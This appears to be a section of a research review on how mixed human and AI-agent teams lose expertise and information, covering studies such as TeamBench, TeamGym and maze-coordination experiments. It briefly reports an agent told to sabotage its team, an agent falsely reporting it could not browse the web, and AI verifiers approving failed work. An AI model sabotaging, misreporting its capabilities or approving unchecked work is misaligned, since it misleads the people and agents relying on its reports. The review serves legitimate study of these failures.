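People can also go wrong by leaving everything to the AI. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided computing tasks among a planner who reads the full requirements, an executor who does the work and a verifier who approves it, and used access controls to stop anyone from doing another role's job. In a study of 40 sessions, people on their own worked through the task directly, while people who worked with AI agents often just gave quick approval. All-human teams put more effort into finding out what their teammates knew. People who approve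 everything avoid overruling an AI with better judgment, but they also miss its mistakes.

### AI teams that compromise with their expert

AI agents can underuse an expert even when they know who it is and have instructions to defer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four language models on classic exercises from research on human groups. In one, the team ranks 15 items by how much they would help the crew of a crashed spacecraft survive on the moon. In another, it does the same for people adrift after a yacht fire, and in a third, it ranks four candidates for student president.

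One model in each team of four received the information behind the correct ranking. Once all four had formed their own opinions, the team learned which member had the most accurate ranking. All members were instructed to start from that ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid compromising. The models then discussed the ranking for four rounds and voted.

The researchers measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. They also tested teams in which all four members had the expert's information:

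| Task | One expert alone | Four experts together | One named expert and three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

A team of four experts did about as well as a single expert, so discussion alone did little harm. Teams of one expert and three less informed models did much worse, with average errors across runs 59% to 82% higher than their own expert's.

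In the two survival exercises, teams did about as badly when they were told who the expert was as when they were not, so their main problem was using the expert's knowledge rather than finding the expert. In one conversation from the moon exercise, the expert refused to rank a heating unit higher because the crew was on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but still proposed eighth place as a compromise.

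Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert, with correlations of 0.55 in the moon exercise and 0.69 in the election. Teams did better when the non-experts deferred and worse when the expert gave way. The pattern was similar in the yacht exercise, but could have been due to chance. These correlations don't prove that compromising caused the losses, but the comparison with four experts makes that likely.

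An automatic search for better instructions reduced the average error in the moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6. The new instructions were for the other members to copy the expert exactly, so the team improved mainly by no longer discussing the problem. Larger teams fell further behind their experts, as one would expect if each additional opinion reduces the expert's influence.

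Compromise can also limit the damage a hostile member does. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results barely suffered. A team that copied one member exactly would lose this protection if it picked the wrong member. Some resistance to an apparent expert therefore makes sense when the others can't confirm that the expert shares their goal.

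Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different models questions from standard AI benchmarks and report shortfalls of 6% to 41%. These shortfalls are for teams that aren't told which member is the expert, and they are measured against an ideal team that gets a question right whenever any member does, not against the team's best model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, the ideal team would score 47.5%. The actual team scored 28%, only one point below its best model.

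When the team learned which member had the most expertise on each question, its score on that exam rose to 36%. Teams with this information beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Unequal AI teams can benefit from knowing whom to trust, particularly when different members are better at different questions. With only 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The survival and election exercises used small models from 2024, so newer models may defer more readily.

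Pappu and colleagues contrast these results with older studies in which human teams performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was. Those studies seem to conflict with the evidence for equality bias. The results may differ because an expert on survival can give reasons that others can check, while someone who glimpsed a faint patch can only say how confident they are.

### Facts that never reach the decision

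Teams can also fail because the person or agent making the decision never receives a crucial fact. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this with legal, financial, medical and software problems. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together were enough to reach the right decision, but only if none was missing. They then gave the facts to a single model or divided them among several agents.

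Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among the agents. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the same facts in longer documents. In one tax problem, an agent might receive a worker's payment of $5,012 directly or have to notice it in an excerpt. A difference in skill can't explain these drops, since the comparison holds the model and the facts fixed. But dividing the facts also changes how the team makes its final decision, so the 22.9-point drop doesn't measure lost messages alone.

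*TeamBench* examined more closely how such facts get lost. The planner's messages contained 79% of the crucial terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The true loss is probably smaller, because the executor may have used some requirements without repeating the terms. The verifiers often failed to notice what was missing. When they gave a verdict on work that had failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time, or 22% if missing verdicts count as rejections.

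One comparison on 155 tasks used Gemini 3 Flash for every role in a team. The team outscored the same model working alone by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the lone model did worst, and by 8.8 points on the next fifth. On the other three fifths, the team scored 7 to 10 points lower. Kim and colleagues suggest that dividing the work gives an agent useful structure when it would otherwise struggle, but also lets a verifier spoil work that was already going well. Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points.

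Sorting the tasks by the lone agent's score may exaggerate this pattern. That score depends partly on luck, so any second attempt, by a team or a lone agent, would tend to score higher on the lowest fifth of tasks and lower on the highest fifth. Across all the tasks, the team's average was only half a point above the lone agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These equal teams are a useful comparison because dividing a task can lose information even when every member has the same ability. The capability gap therefore isn't necessarily the reason an unequal team does worse than its best member. Pappu and colleagues could blame differences in expertise because their teams of four experts did well under the same procedure.

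Agents can also lose information by believing each other too readily. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, including many with cooperative tasks, and found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent wrongly said that it couldn't access the web because its browser was off, although it could have used another tool. Other agents may accept such a false report and stop trying. A system whose procedures don't include a check is then only as reliable as its least reliable member.

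The wording of the task strongly affected whether agents asked each other for information. They tended to contact a colleague when told in the instructions who held a missing document, but often didn't when given only a directory of colleagues. In one legal case, nobody contacted the colleague who had an expert's report, and the final report listed it as "not provided".

These agents trusted their colleagues too much, while those in the survival exercises trusted their expert too little. In both cases, the agents didn't adjust their trust to how reliable the other agent was. Telling agents to defer more would help in the survival exercises but could worsen the problem of unchecked reports.

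### Letting the stronger agent begin

Two agents can also waste what they know because they describe it differently. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together their maps showed the whole maze. They could write whatever they liked, but had to agree on every move. A score of 1 means they reached the goal, and a lower score reflects how far they got.

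The researchers first tested 32 models alone. Half solved almost every maze when they had the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they received the same information as two partial maps. Almost all did reliably worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 mini could solve such mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal only 1% of the time.

In one failed conversation, an agent gave positions as row then column, while its partner read them as column then row. The adviser and patient who attach opposite meanings to "positive" have the same problem.

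When a strong model worked with a weak one, the result usually depended on which wrote first:

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker | Mixed pair, stronger begins | Mixed pair, weaker begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
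| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

When o3, the stronger model, began, it set out a coordinate system, described its map, asked for the missing squares and proposed a move. When GPT-4.1 mini began, it explained only some of the symbols. This opening led o3 to use less of its ability, partly imitating GPT-4.1 mini's style and planning only a move or so ahead.

Davidson and colleagues had a stronger model, o3, write the opening message to a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. The message substantially improved the pair's result, even though it couldn't have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half of the map. When o3 was brought in later, it helped less the longer the two weaker models had already talked. A strong agent may therefore help more by starting the conversation than by joining later.

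Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve. Two copies of GPT-5 lost almost nothing by working together, which supports this. But replacing one of them with GPT-5 nano lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.82 at best, so improving both agents may solve the problem when improving only one does not. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a small maze leaves out much of what makes real projects difficult.

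### One weak member in a strong team

The damage a weak member does to a team can depend more on its role than on the size of the capability gap. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. They first gave every role to a relatively strong model, Qwen Plus, then replaced one member at a time with the weaker Qwen1.5 32B. They ran each version ten times and counted how many of the required functions worked.

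A weak engineer made the project fail. The team still produced plenty of code for the amount of text it processed, so its efficiency alone did not reveal the failure. Weak managers and architects did less damage, but they also reduced the share of the project that worked.

A weak tester made the team more efficient and cheaper because it missed more faults and sent less work back to the engineer for repair. But it also reduced the share of the project that worked, so it helped only if saving money mattered more than finishing the software.

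Several weak members together lowered a team's performance more than the weakest one did alone. Xu and colleagues found that they could predict the combined effect well by multiplying the separate effects. For example, if replacing one member with a weaker one leaves a team with 80% of its original performance, and replacing another leaves it with 70%, making both replacements leaves it with 56%. This makes sense when each member builds on the previous one's work, because good code can't fully make up for a bad design.

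The multiplication rule may not apply where members can correct each other or work on separate parts. For example, a person judging faint images can do better with a weaker partner than alone. The study also used older models on a single kind of project, so its estimates for each role may not carry over to other teams.

### Adapting to a weaker partner

A strong agent can also harm a team by choosing plans that rely on an equally strong partner. Suppose one plan is worth 100 and a simpler one is worth 80, but either is worth nothing if the partner fails. An equally capable partner would always succeed, so an agent that assumes it has one will choose the first plan. If its partner instead succeeds half the time with the first plan and 90% of the time with the second, the plans are worth 50 and 72 on average, and the second is better. An agent that improves without learning about its partner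 may find more plans of the first kind and become a worse teammate.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired a strong chess program with a much weaker one on the same side. In one version, one of the two was picked at random to make each move. In another, one partner chose the type of piece and the other chose where to move it. Programs that the researchers had adapted to a weaker partner did better in these games than a leading chess program, even though they were worse at ordinary chess. A move that is strong in ordinary chess can be bad in these games if it leaves the weaker partner in a position that only an expert could handle.

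Earlier work found a similar problem in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and serve meals together. Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people. Agents that practised with a model of human players did better with people. The difficulty came partly from unfamiliar habits, since even a skilled partner can do something unexpected.

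Hanabi, a cooperative card game, tests this more directly because players can see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on limited hints. Two agents that train together can develop a code that nobody else understands. Davidson and colleagues recount that Hu and colleagues made meaningful progress in 2020 on training agents to play with partners they had never met. The agents in this research still had the same fixed set of possible actions, whereas the agents in the maze experiments had to work out how to communicate in ordinary language.

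One comparison in those experiments comes close to testing whether a wider gap makes cooperation worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 when paired with a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76 with a copy of itself. With the much weaker Flash-Lite, however, Pro scored only 0.54 when it began the conversation, while Flash scored 0.71 when it began. When Flash-Lite began, the scores were 0.58 with Pro and 0.61 with Flash, too close to tell apart.

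Davidson and colleagues noticed that Pro tended to write short messages. Another copy of Pro could work with these, but Flash-Lite did better with the longer messages from Flash. Pro was the worse partner for Flash-Lite because it explained less, not because it was abler. Grok 3 mini remained effective with several weaker partners. When one of them wrongly objected to a move, Grok reviewed what each of the two could see on the map, explained the mistake and asked whether they now agreed.
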